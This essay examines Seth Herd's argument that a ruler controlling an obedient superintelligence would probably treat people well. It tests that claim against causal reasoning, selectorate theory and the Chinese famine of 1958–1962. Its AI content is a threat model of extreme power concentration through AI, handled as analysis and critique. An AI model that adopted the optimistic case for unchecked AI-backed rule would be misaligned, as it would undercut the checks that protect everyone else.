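# Do dictatorships cause suffering mainly through incompetence, ignorance and greed, and would removing these change the outcome?

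## The argument and the distinctions it needs

Historians and political scientists have long disagreed about whether people suffer under dictators because the rulers meant the harm, blundered into it or profited from it. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question because they think one person or a very small group might come to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. They want to know how such a ruler would treat everyone else. "Ruler" here means one person, or a very small group, whose power no court, election or rival can check.

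Seth Herd, who writes on how to make advanced AI do what people intend, gives a guardedly optimistic answer. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he states that "incompetence, ignorance, and greed are the causes of most suffering under dictatorships". (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) For incompetence and ignorance, he cites a Soviet party chief who promised to triple his region's meat output and wrecked its herds, and Mao's campaign against sparrows. For greed, he cites Leopold II's rubber trade in the Congo and the American seizure of Native American land. He adds that famines from poor management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes that the ratio depends on how many deaths rulers did not want but accepted as side effects.

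Herd's longest example is the last period of Russian serfdom. Freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles, and some of the worst extraction seems to have come when a noble family faced financial ruin. Sadistic abuse happened but appears to have been rare. Herd interprets this as the behavior of people who gave a small positive weight to the welfare of others. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his argument than as evidence for it.

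Herd's list is one-sided because it leaves out Stalin's Great Terror and the Holocaust, in which rulers ordered the killing outright. The United States was not a dictatorship when it took Native American land. Herd also uses deaths to support a claim about suffering, which gives great weight to famine and almost none to the decades of fear or imprisonment that people survive.

The historical claim is a step towards a forecast. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

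1. Most harm under past dictators came from incompetence, ignorance and greed.
2. A loyal superintelligence removes all three. It removes insecurity as well, because a ruler whose AI has no rival need not fear revolt or murder.
3. The ruler's treatment of people then depends only on the ruler's preferences.
4. Most people's preferences are, on balance, kind.
5. So the outcome is probably good.

A "loyal" or "obedient" AI does what its controller intends, whatever that is, and has no aims that override the controller's. On premise 4, Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and he thinks the vast majority qualify. His essay adds that secure power would improve such people over time. He does not rely on this improvement in the comments under a companion debate with a pseudonymous opponent, cousin_it and Herd (2026), *How risky would it be to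 make powerful AI obey one or…*. He writes there that nobody's values need to change, as long as the ruler cares about people's wellbeing slightly more than he wants them to suffer.

Different evidence bears on each step. Evidence on premise 1 comes from the Chinese famine of 1958–1962, the Soviet grain seizures of 1932–33, forced rubber collection in the Congo, and the two hardest cases for the premise, the Great Terror and the Holocaust. The closest available tests of premise 2 are the autocracies that already use AI and the autocrats who were already competent and well informed. Evidence on premise 3 comes from rulers with oil money, who could fund their rule without relying on their subjects, and evidence on premise 4 comes from experiments on power. Nobody has observed a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, so the conclusion rests on reasoning about an imagined one.

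The conclusion depends less on premise 1 than it seems to. If most past harm had come from insecurity, premise 1 would be false, but the conclusion could still hold, because insecurity would also be gone under premise 2. The argument would be weaker if some harm came from a source that wealth, safety and good advice don't remove. Herd's three categories are too few to show whether such sources exist.

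### Seven sources of harm

Suppose that a province starves after a ruler's agents take its grain. Any of seven sources could lie behind the same deaths.

| Source | Definition | In the starving province |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Choosing means that fail to achieve the ruler's own ends | The ruler wants the province fed and orders a planting method that ruins the crop |
| Ignorance | Lacking relevant facts, either because they never reached the ruler or because the ruler refused or punished them | The ruler takes the usual share of a harvest half the size that officials reported |
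| Greed | Harming people to take their labour, land or goods | The ruler sells the grain and keeps the money |
| Insecurity | Harming people for fear of losing power or life | The province has backed a rival, and the ruler expects hunger to break it |
| Ideology | Harming people because a doctrine says they must be changed, removed or sacrificed | The doctrine says that peasants who own land must disappear as a class |
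| Indifference | Giving others' welfare little or no weight, so that their suffering is an accepted side effect | The grain pays for foreign machinery; the ruler knows what this costs in lives and goes ahead |
| Cruelty | Wanting people to suffer for its own sake | The ruler wants them to starve |

Some of these causes are easy to confuse. A ruler who never saw the agronomists' correct warnings about a planting method is ignorant, while one who read them and still expects the method to work is incompetent. Greed and insecurity can lead to the same seizure of grain, because rulers often take grain to feed a palace guard. A greedy ruler would keep taking it even if his throne were perfectly safe, but one who was only insecure would stop. An insecure ruler shoots people who might threaten him, such as a general who could lead a coup, while an ideological ruler shoots even harmless people because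 they belong to a group his doctrine condemns, such as shopkeepers.

Indifference and cruelty matter most for Herd's argument, and a hypothetical offer shows how they differ. A ruler is told he can have the foreign machinery for free, without anyone starving. A cruel ruler refuses because he wants people to starve, while an indifferent ruler accepts if he gives other people any weight at all. Herd expects a superintelligence to make such offers constantly, about everything. A ruler who gives others exactly zero weight would have no reason to prefer the outcome without starvation, but Herd argues that zero weight is rare, since the average person gives strangers little in charity but seldom nothing.

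There are also two kinds of ignorance. Sometimes the facts never reach the ruler, as when a county official forges the harvest figures and everyone above him believes them. Sometimes the ruler keeps the facts out, as when he jails an official for reporting a shortage and the official's colleagues learn to report plenty. An AI adviser that knows everything and answers truthfully would fix the first kind. It would fix the second only if the ruler asked it, and a ruler who jails people for bad news has shown that he would rather not ask. Herd acknowledges that a ruler could gather human flatterers and never put the question to the AI, and that people's dislike of hard questions will push them to order the AI to flatter them. He still thinks most rulers would hear the truth, partly because ordering an AI to soften its answers is a deliberate act that the ruler would remember, unlike ordinary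 self-deception.

*Famine Crimes in International Law* (Marcus 2003) uses the same division to propose two degrees of famine crime. A person commits the first by knowingly creating, inflicting or prolonging conditions that starve a significant number of people, and the second by recklessly ignoring evidence that their own policies are doing so. Marcus classifies the crimes by what the official knew or chose not to know, regardless of motive. This suits a court but is too coarse for Herd's question, because greed, ideology, indifference and cruelty can all motivate a first-degree famine crime, and a superintelligence would affect them differently.

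### The counterfactual test

To find out how much a source contributed to a harm, we can ask whether the harm would still have happened if the ruler had been free of one named constraint and everything else had stayed the same. This counterfactual test goes back to David Hume. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) quotes his definition of a cause: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

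Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have worked out what follows from the idea. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case of disease as something without which the case would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later, other conditions being fixed. They then give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

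| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Without smoking, the rate among people who do both falls from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. Without drinking, the rate falls to 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142%. If neither habit ever blocks the effect of the other, the 12 cases consist of 1 that would have happened anyway, 2 due to drinking alone, 3 due to smoking alone, and 6 that needed both and are therefore counted in both shares.

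A famine death can work the same way. Suppose a woman starves because officials inflated the harvest figures (ignorance), because the ruler exported the supposed surplus for cash (greed), because soldiers stopped her from leaving in case refugees spread unrest (insecurity), and because the ruler had heard rumours of hunger and did not care enough to check (indifference). She would have lived if any one of these had been different, so each of the four accounts for the whole of her death.

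So Herd's first premise can be true without contradicting people who blame something else. "Most of these deaths needed ignorance" and "most of these deaths needed indifference" can both be true of the same deaths. The ten-to-one comparison of famine with malice obscures this by assigning each death a single cause. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute with the same flaw. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40% was left over. But the sum of causal shares has no upper limit, so the shares due to other causes did not limit the share due to work.

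The result of a comparison also depends on which factors vary in it. Rothman and Greenland retell an example about fowl whose legs turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains concludes that the trait is genetic, while a farmer who owns only the susceptible strain and varies the feed concludes that it comes from the diet. Every dictator so far has been mortal and could be overthrown. Comparing dictators therefore shows how differences in danger matter, but not what a ruler would do in no danger. This supports Herd's claim that historical leaders are only tangential evidence about a ruler with a superintelligence, but it also means that he cannot draw much reassurance from them.

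The effect of removing a constraint also depends on how it is removed. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) examines the share of a disease that would disappear if one of its causes did. She argues that this figure means little as a forecast until someone names an intervention that removes the cause and changes nothing else. For example, persuading people to eat and exercise differently would affect mortality very differently from mass liposuction or gene therapy, though all three would reduce obesity.

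Herd's second premise has this problem. A free press and an obedient AI would both end a ruler's ignorance of a famine, but the press would also tell the public, which gives the ruler a reason to act, while the AI might tell only the ruler. A superintelligence would end greed by making its owner so rich that nobody's labour is worth taking, but the owner would then also stop needing a living, working population. Herd writes that rulers have historically treated their subjects according to how much they needed the subjects' loyalty, so his proposal would also remove a reason to treat them well. Cousin_it replies with one of Herd's own examples, noting that the early United States did not need Native Americans for anything and that this did not protect them.

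### What better information leaves in place

It is tempting to slide from "the ruler was not cruel" to "the ruler would have stopped had he known". A simple inequality, which is not Herd's own, shows the gap between the two. A ruler goes ahead with a harmful act when

*g* + *s* + *d* > *w* × *h*

where *g* is the wealth the ruler expects from the act, *s* is the safety he expects from it, *d* is the value that a doctrine or personal project gives it, *h* is the suffering he expects it to cause, and *w* is the weight he gives to each unit of that suffering. Incompetence is a wrong estimate of what the act will bring. Ignorance includes a wrong estimate of *h*. Indifference is a *w* close to zero, and cruelty is a *w* below zero, which makes suffering a benefit.

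Suppose the ruler values the machinery that exported grain will buy at 100 and counts every thousand deaths as a loss of 1. His officials tell him that exporting the grain will kill 20,000 people, a loss of 20, so he exports it. If the true figure was 60,000, he was badly misinformed, but he would have exported the grain even if he had known, because the loss would still have been only 60. If it was 200,000, the truth would have stopped him. He is ignorant in both cases, but only in the second would knowing the truth have changed his decision. Proof that a dictator received false reports is therefore little evidence that ignorance caused the suffering. We also need to know what he did when accurate reports reached him.

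Herd's argument is strong because it relies on more than information. A superintelligence could reduce *g* to zero by building the machinery for free, and *s* to zero by guaranteeing the ruler's safety. If *d* is also zero, any positive *w* is enough to keep the grain in the province, which is why Herd's argument requires so little goodwill.

But the machine does not change *d*. If the ruler's doctrine values the end of private farming at 100, it will still do so when machinery is free and the throne is safe, so only *w* protects the peasants. A ruler with a very small *w* will override them for a very small *d*. Better information could still lower *d* by persuading the ruler that the doctrine is false, and Herd expects decades of honest conversation with an AI to have roughly that effect. This might well work if the doctrine rests on a factual mistake, but there is no such mistake to correct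 if it rests on a preference about what kind of people should exist.

### Winning coalitions

Political scientists have a standard account of why rulers who want to stay in power harm their subjects, even without cruelty or error. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters, from the winning coalition, the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler can spend money on public goods, such as clean water and courts, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards, such as contracts and permission to steal, which benefit only the coalition. A ruler who has 1,000 units to spend and needs the support of ten generals can give each of them 100. Divided among a million voters, the same sum gives each a thousandth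 of a unit, so a ruler who needs a million votes does better to build waterworks. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate are also unusually loyal, because a defector is easy to replace and will probably have no place under the next ruler. The ruler can therefore neglect everybody else and stay in power, but risks a coup by spending on the public at the generals' expense.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues checked this against records of leaders' time in office. They used a large black market in currency as the marker of bad policy, and peace with fast income growth as the marker of good policy. Leaders with small coalitions had a 10% chance of lasting 19 years with bad policy, but only 13.5 years with good policy. Leaders with large coalitions had the same chance of lasting 8 years with bad policy and 12.5 years with good policy. Good policy did help small-coalition leaders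 slightly in their early years.

The four researchers behind these figures call their own measures "crude and primitive", and they score coalition size on a scale with only five steps. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical technique in the group's later book suffers from omitted variable bias, which means that it leaves out something relevant and attributes its effect to the variables that remain. Some of the effect attributed to coalition size may therefore come from other parts of democracy. These problems would affect the estimated size of the effect but not the reasoning about generals and waterworks, which does not depend on the regressions.

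The theory raises a problem for premise 1. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reject the view that leaders choose ruinous policies out of ignorance or ideological blinders, and they expect such leaders to ignore good advice. A policy that impoverishes the country but keeps the ruler in office is competent by the definition in the table, because it achieves the ruler's own end. Some of what Herd classes as incompetence may belong under insecurity. By itself, that change does little to weaken his argument, since a superintelligence is supposed to remove insecurity too.

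If machines do the work of soldiers, police and tax collectors, the winning coalition shrinks to nobody. With no generals to bribe and no voters to please, the ruler loses a motive for plunder and the motive for the waterworks. Fear of revolt has also given rulers reasons both to harm people and to help them. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model rulers who answer a revolutionary threat either by suppressing freedoms such as assembly or by buying people off with more public goods, depending partly on where the government's revenue comes from. The theory describes what rulers do to keep power, so it makes no prediction about a ruler who cannot lose it. Premise 3 fills that gap with the ruler's preferences.

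### Whether harm for gain is evil enough

A commenter on Herd's essay objected that the whole approach excuses the guilty. Most people have a chance nearly every day to snatch a weaker person's purse and run, the commenter wrote, and good people differ from bad ones in whether they would do it. On this view, a ruler who tortures people for profit fails that test, and showing that he did it for money, when the profit was tiny compared with the harm, proves that he is evil in the ordinary sense of the word. The commenter saw no comfort in the idea that future overlords will hurt people only when they gain from it.

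The philosopher Claudia Card has defended a similar view of evil. Her theory, as the bookseller Angus & Robertson summarises it, distinguishes evils from ordinary wrongs by the seriousness of the harm, not by the wrongdoer's state of mind. Evildoers may be negligent or unscrupulous in pursuing their goals, and need not be sadists. By that definition, every example Herd lists could be an evil, including those he blames on bad management, if the negligence was culpable.

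Herd replied that the objection doesn't apply to his scenario, where profit would no longer matter because the ruler's AI could outproduce everyone else to an arbitrary degree. He also called the idea that only evil people do bad things a poor theory of psychology, and repeated that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism. He added that "usually" was the important word in his claim, and that he had never called the arrangement safe.

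The objection doesn't affect the forecast if it is only about the word "evil". Herd can grant that Leopold II was evil and still say that a Leopold with free rubber would have had no reason to cut off hands. But the objection also offers evidence about character. If someone inflicts harm *h* for a gain *g*, knowing how great the harm is, his *w* must be less than *g*/*h*, so anyone who orders an atrocity for a trivial profit can have very little goodwill at most. Cousin_it says much the same about people in general, arguing that history sets an upper bound on how good they are by nature and that the bound is quite low. Herd only needs *w* to be above zero, which is consistent with a low upper bound. But even with his wealth and safety assured, such a ruler would have very little goodwill to weigh against anything else he wanted.

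## The Chinese famine of 1958–1962

The Chinese famine of 1958–1962 is the strongest case for premise 1. It killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine on record. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to turn one of the world's poorest countries into an industrial power within a few years. Nobody has shown that Mao wanted the peasants to starve. His officials lied to him about the harvest, and some of the farming methods he backed were absurd. But people also warned him, and he punished some of them for it.

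### How the famine happened

By the late 1950s the state controlled almost all of China's food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how the system worked. The government had abolished private ownership of farmland and banned private trade. Peasants, who made up about 80% of the population, worked on collective farms and ate in communal kitchens, and the party ran campaigns against anyone who hid grain at home. Around November each year the state took its share of the harvest, a step known as procurement. It fed the cities with this grain, exported some in exchange for industrial equipment, and put some into reserves. Each village had to live on what remained until the next harvest. If that ran out, the villagers could not buy food, and the government did not let them leave.

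The Great Leap Forward began in late 1957. Party leaders, hoping to catch up with Britain in fifteen years, moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and construction. Local officials competed to report record harvests. Planners who believed the reports took land out of grain production and sped up exports, and communal kitchens served large meals. Actual grain output per person stayed roughly level in 1958 and fell by 15% in 1959. The government blamed the weather. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) finds signs of exceptionally bad weather at several weather stations, but hardly enough to explain why some regions lost so much more grain than others.

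Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, openly criticised the Leap when party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959. According to Ó Gráda, Peng complained less about hunger than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. Mao turned on him anyway and started a purge of "rightists", a label that could cover anyone who doubted the Leap. The purge reached the provinces. In Anhui, a deputy governor, Zhang Kaifan, heard rumours of famine and opposed the policies behind it. The provincial leader reported him to Mao, who called him a member of Peng's clique, and Zhang lost his post. Anhui went on to lose about 18% of its people, the highest share of any province.

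In the autumn of 1959 the state took a larger share of a smaller harvest. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring, mostly among young children and the old. People ate unripe crops in the fields and tried to reach the cities, where there was more food. James C. Scott, reviewing *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, in the London Review of Books, recounts how militiamen stopped most of those heading for the cities, arrested them and beat them.

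The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, by which time a large proportion of the victims had already died. It then sent workers back to their villages, cut city rations, and let households cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on their own strips of land. In 1961 it moved large amounts of grain into the countryside, reduced its reserves by 30 million tonnes, and began to import more grain than it exported.

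### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of almost three. The demographer Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million deaths and Judith Banister 30 million. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who worked from party records, estimated 36 million, according to Mirsky's review of Yang's *Tombstone*. The historian Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) estimates at least 45 million.

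The estimates differ partly because they draw on different records. Dikötter started from the scholar Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million, which was based on local gazetteers, and raised it because party archives record more deaths. The estimates also depend on the death rate each author assumes for an ordinary year, because they count only the deaths above that rate, known as excess deaths. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed rate by one death per thousand lowers the toll by about 650,000 a year, or almost two million over three years.

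Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda thinks is implausibly low. The rate just after the 1949 revolution was probably about 25 per thousand, and if the Communists had cut it to 10 in under a decade, they would have saved more than thirty million lives before the famine began. Ó Gráda notes that demographers' estimates of the famine's death toll ranged from 18 to 32.5 million before Dikötter's book.

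Dikötter estimates that officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death during the famine. Ó Gráda finds the anecdotes of local terror compelling but calls the number a weakly supported guess. If it is right, about one victim in eighteen died this way, and Herd's claim that bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice would still hold. But separating malice from bad management is artificial here, because militiamen who beat villagers for hiding grain or running away were carrying out the policy that starved the others.

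### Why the most productive provinces starved

Meng and colleagues argue that a failed harvest and excessive state procurement cannot by themselves explain the famine, because the countryside as a whole still had plenty of food. They estimate that the average villager needed 804 calories a day to stay alive, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child development. After procurement from the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the survival level. To push the average below the survival level, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, three to four times the recorded rate.

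This calculation depends on figures that the government corrected after Mao's death. Ó Gráda warns that the margin was much narrower if the output data still contain the Leap's exaggerations and refer to unhusked grain. Meng and colleagues answer that they chose their other assumptions to make food look scarce, and that they reach the same conclusion when they estimate harvests without the official figures.

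If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far too little. Death rates did vary much more between provinces during the famine than in other years. Meng and colleagues found no clear relationship between a province's grain output per person and its death rate in normal years. Surprisingly, during the famine, the provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates.

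Inflated harvest reports could have created a false impression of this pattern, if officials in the hungriest provinces had also exaggerated the most. To rule this out, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's output from rainfall, temperature, the suitability of the land for grain, land area and rural population. In the years outside the Leap, these explained 93% of the variation in output. They then looked for the same pattern in 511 counties. They had no county death records, so they used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth, since a severe famine leaves few people who were born during it or just before. Counties with good growing conditions had fewer such survivors than counties with poor ones. The main sample of 19 provinces leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, two of the hardest hit, but they report that their results do not change when they include every province with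 data.

Their explanation is how the state set its quotas. Planners fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests. The planners aimed to leave peasants enough food to keep working and to take the rest, so they took a much larger share from productive regions. When the harvest fell short, the quotas stayed the same.

Two imaginary provinces with equal populations show what this does. In kilograms of grain per person per year, Meng and colleagues' two thresholds come to about 190 for health and work and 82 for survival. Suppose that the planners intend to leave everyone 190, and that the harvest then falls by 30% in both provinces. (This is twice the real national fall in 1959, to make the effect easy to see.)

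| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive province | Poor province |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 210 | 50 |
| Expected to remain | 190 | 190 |
| Actual harvest | 280 | 168 |
| Left after the fixed quota | 70 | 118 |
| Left if the state takes the same total but shares the loss equally | 94 | 94 |

The productive province still grows far more grain, but it has lost 120 kilograms per person while the poor province has lost 72, and its quota is not adjusted for the loss. Its people fall below the survival level, while those in the poor province go hungry but live. In the last row, the state collects the same amount of grain as before, and nobody starves in either province.

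Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of all famine deaths. They also test it directly and find that death rates were higher in provinces where the harvest fell further below what planners would have expected. Ó Gráda had earlier found that the famine was worst where harvests fell most, which fits the quota explanation, but also that it was worst in China's poorest regions, which is harder to reconcile with it. The two findings need not conflict, because a region can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor.

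This finding supports Herd's argument about as strongly as any could. Mao could have had the same grain for his cities and steel mills without a large share of the deaths if his government had been able to learn the true size of the harvest and adjust the quotas.

### Ambitious officials

Some provincial leaders took more grain from their peasants than others, and quotas alone do not explain the difference. Kung and Chen (2011) argue in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* that career incentives do. The Communist Party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members. Alternates who won promotion gained much greater privileges, status and power, while full members could rise only to the Politburo, the small group at the top, which had few openings. Alternates therefore had more to gain by showing zeal, and the provinces they governed had excess procurement about 3% higher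 and about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen attribute about 16% of the excess death rate to political rank.

That figure is now in doubt. In 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review issued an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), warning that errors may make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method, comparing leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership and should otherwise have been much alike. The difference in procurement between them was three times the average difference between all alternates and all full members. This supports the idea that ambition mattered, but it does not confirm the 16% figure.

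Shortly before the Leap, Mao made an exception and promoted some radical full members of lower rank. Kung suggests he did this to show the other full members, who had little to strive for, that he would reward zeal. If so, Mao caused some of his own ignorance by rewarding zeal, because zealous officials had the most reason to claim that the villages could spare the grain.

### The war on sparrows

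Herd's sparrow campaign is a good example of incompetence. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang et al., 2025) traces it to 1955, when farmers told Mao that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that attack crops, and feed their young mostly on them. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reminded Mao that Frederick the Great had tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead anyway, and from 1958 millions of people smashed nests, shot at sparrows with slingshots, and banged pots to keep them from landing until they died of exhaustion. The campaign killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

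Nobody had counted the sparrows, so Frank and colleagues used an ecological model to score how suitable each county was as sparrow habitat, assuming that the best habitat had the most birds to lose. Before the campaign, a county's score had no relationship with its harvests. Afterwards, for each standard deviation increase in the score, rice yields fell by 5.3% more and wheat yields by 8.7% more. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the same counties, which makes it less likely that some other feature of the Leap caused the losses. They estimate that the killing of sparrows explains about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields.

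The state then raised grain quotas in the counties that had lost the most birds. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that the central government really expected the campaign to produce more grain. Death rates in the high-suitability counties rose by 9.6% relative to the others, which implies nearly two million excess deaths across the country. That is between 4% and 12% of all famine deaths, depending on which estimate of the total is right.

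The end of the campaign matters as much for premise 2 as its beginning. In November 1959 the academy's party secretary, Zhang Jinfu, sent Mao a report with detailed data on what sparrows eat. Mao read it, and in March 1960, only months after purging Peng Dehuai, he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. He would not listen to criticism of the Leap as a whole, but he gave up one of its methods when scientists showed him that it wasn't achieving what he wanted.

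### Why the shares do not add up

Adding the shares of deaths due to quotas (32–43%), careers (about 16%) and sparrows (4–12%), then attributing the rest to Mao's priorities, would be a mistake. Critics made the same mistake when they subtracted smoking and diet from 100% to find out how much cancer was due to work.

Often a death would not have happened without several of these causes. If insects ate a village's wheat because the sparrows were gone, and the village starved because its quota was not lowered to account for the loss, the deaths count in full towards the share attributed to each cause.

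Because all three studies compare places with one another, they can detect only causes that were stronger in some provinces or counties than in others. Mao's decision to relaunch the Leap after Lushan and the decision to pay for industry with grain applied to the whole country. These decisions could have been necessary for nearly every death and still not appear in any of the percentages.

### What Mao knew

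By late 1958 Mao knew that the Great Leap Forward was killing people. Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, describes how he condemned officials that autumn for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. Mao said officials pursued production at the expense of people's lives because they feared the party would call them rightists. He demanded that they correct the abuses, but he would not give up the Leap.

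After the Lushan conference, Mao brought back the policies he had condemned, along with a harsher version of the campaign that had first frightened the officials, and pressed both into the spring of 1960. He then expressed concern about abnormal deaths again, but didn't apply the pressure needed to stop them. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have known what a second round would do, and that he wilfully ignored the lessons of the first "for the sake of achieving extreme ideological and developmental goals".

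Ó Gráda attributes more of the famine to ignorance. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening at its height. China had no Soviet-style secret police to report independently on the provinces, so Beijing relied on local officials, whom it monitored badly. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, discovered the scale of the disaster only when he visited his home village. In late October 1960 graphic reports from Xinyang, a region of Henan province, left Mao "visibly shaken", and concessions to the peasants followed. Ó Gráda holds Mao responsible for the policies but thinks that "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" differ from starving millions on purpose. Yang Jisheng judges Mao more harshly. In Yang's account of Xinyang, as Ian Johnson summarises it for ChinaFile, one person in eight died while Mao and his courtiers ignored desperate pleas.

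Bernstein and Ó Gráda can both be right. Mao knew that this kind of policy starved people, because he had said so. He probably did not know how many it was starving in the winter of 1959–60. In the earlier inequality, *h*, the suffering he expected, was well above zero but stayed far too low, partly because he had purged people who might have corrected his estimate. Under Marcus's scheme, this would be at least a second-degree famine crime, which an official commits by recklessly ignoring the evidence.

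One remark by Mao would settle the matter if it meant what some historians think it does. *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), Dikötter's article for the International Herald Tribune, quotes Mao as telling a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959 that it was better to let half of the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. A fuller version appears in a collection of documents by the historian Zhou Xun. *A calamity made by man*, O'Neill's review of that collection, calls the remark "proof irrefutable" that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it.

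The historian Anthony Garnaut objected that Mao was talking about factories, and the surviving minutes support him. *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (1959), a Wilson Center Digital Archive transcript from the Hebei provincial archives, records Mao's comments on 26 March. Bo Yibo, who was in charge of industry, was discussing which projects to cut, and Deng Xiaoping had just urged that the cuts be bloody. Mao replied that spreading resources too thin would wreck the Leap. He asked whether everyone dies, or only half, if nobody has enough to eat. He went straight on to the 1,078 industrial projects in the plan, saying that he would approve of them if the country could finish them, but asking why it should take on so many if it could not.

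Read in full, the quotation is an argument for denying resources to half of the projects so that the rest could succeed, not evidence that Mao was willing to let half the peasants die. Doing so would also have reduced industrial spending, which would have helped the countryside. The case against Mao does not need the quotation, since Bernstein's evidence shows that he had known about the starvation for months. According to Dikötter's article, Mao also ordered the party at the Shanghai meetings to take up to a third of the grain, and Garnaut's objection about factories does not address that order. Procurement did approach 30% of the harvest at its peak.

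### Removing one constraint at a time

The counterfactual test gives different answers for the different constraints on Mao.

**Facts that never reached him.** If Beijing had known every county's true harvest in the autumn of 1959, the planners would have had good reason to reduce quotas where the crop had failed and raise them elsewhere, because they wanted peasants to stay alive and working. In the two-province example, this saves everyone and the state still collects as much grain. True reports would also have shown that the surplus that had encouraged the government to export grain and plant less of it did not exist. The estimate of 32–43% roughly indicates the scale of the problem, but it doesn't predict the effect of better information alone. Meng and colleagues blame the rigid quotas on political tension and a weak administration as well as poor communication, and a government that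 learns of a shortage in December still has to get grain to the villages by February. A superintelligence could help with both the reporting and the delivery. It could also measure harvests by satellite, so the figures would not depend on frightened officials being honest.

**Facts he refused.** The timing of the Lushan conference suggests that this constraint mattered most. Mao purged Peng in the summer of 1959, the state over-collected grain that autumn, and deaths peaked the following spring. If Mao had accepted the criticism and continued the corrections he had ordered in 1958, most of the people who died in 1960 would probably have lived. A perfectly informed adviser alone would not have changed the outcome, because Mao had already been told enough and had attacked the person who told him.

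If Mao refused to listen to Peng out of insecurity, because he saw him as a rival, he might have listened to an adviser that could never take his place. The sparrow report is some evidence for this, since he acted on it and it came from scientists who posed no threat to him. But if he refused because he was committed to the Leap, he would have had the same reason to dismiss an AI that told him to stop. Bernstein's conclusion supports commitment to the Leap as the motive, but nobody can separate the two motives with confidence, because Mao had tied his authority to the campaign's success.

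**Bad technique.** A perfect adviser would almost certainly have helped Mao avoid bad farming methods. He wanted more grain, and killing sparrows produced less. So did close planting, in which peasants sowed seedlings several times more densely than usual, on the false theory that plants of the same species do not compete. Peasants also ploughed up to 66 centimetres deep, where 15 to 20 was normal, which probably did more harm than good. These methods had few defenders once their results were clear, and Mao could have corrected them without giving up anything he valued. He had ignored Zhu Xi's warning about the sparrows, but Zhu could offer only historical examples and a request for more research. A superintelligence could have predicted the insect outbreaks county by county and then been proved right.

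**The priority given to exports and industry.** China exported about 2% of its grain during the late 1950s. On the standard estimate of 200 million tonnes for the 1958 harvest, this was 4 million tonnes, enough to feed 21 million people for a year at the healthier of the two food consumption levels used by Meng and colleagues. The government also had large reserves, which it drew down in 1961. It could therefore have saved a great many people, but in 1959 it put machinery, cities and future stocks first.

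Better advice might not have changed that order of priorities, since Mao restarted the Leap after learning that it starved people. The free machinery in Herd's argument would have done more than advice, because China exported the grain to pay for equipment. But Mao also wanted a countryside without private plots, kitchens or trade, and banning these took away the peasants' usual ways of surviving a bad year. Someone who valued collective life for its own sake would still have wanted those bans, even with free machinery.

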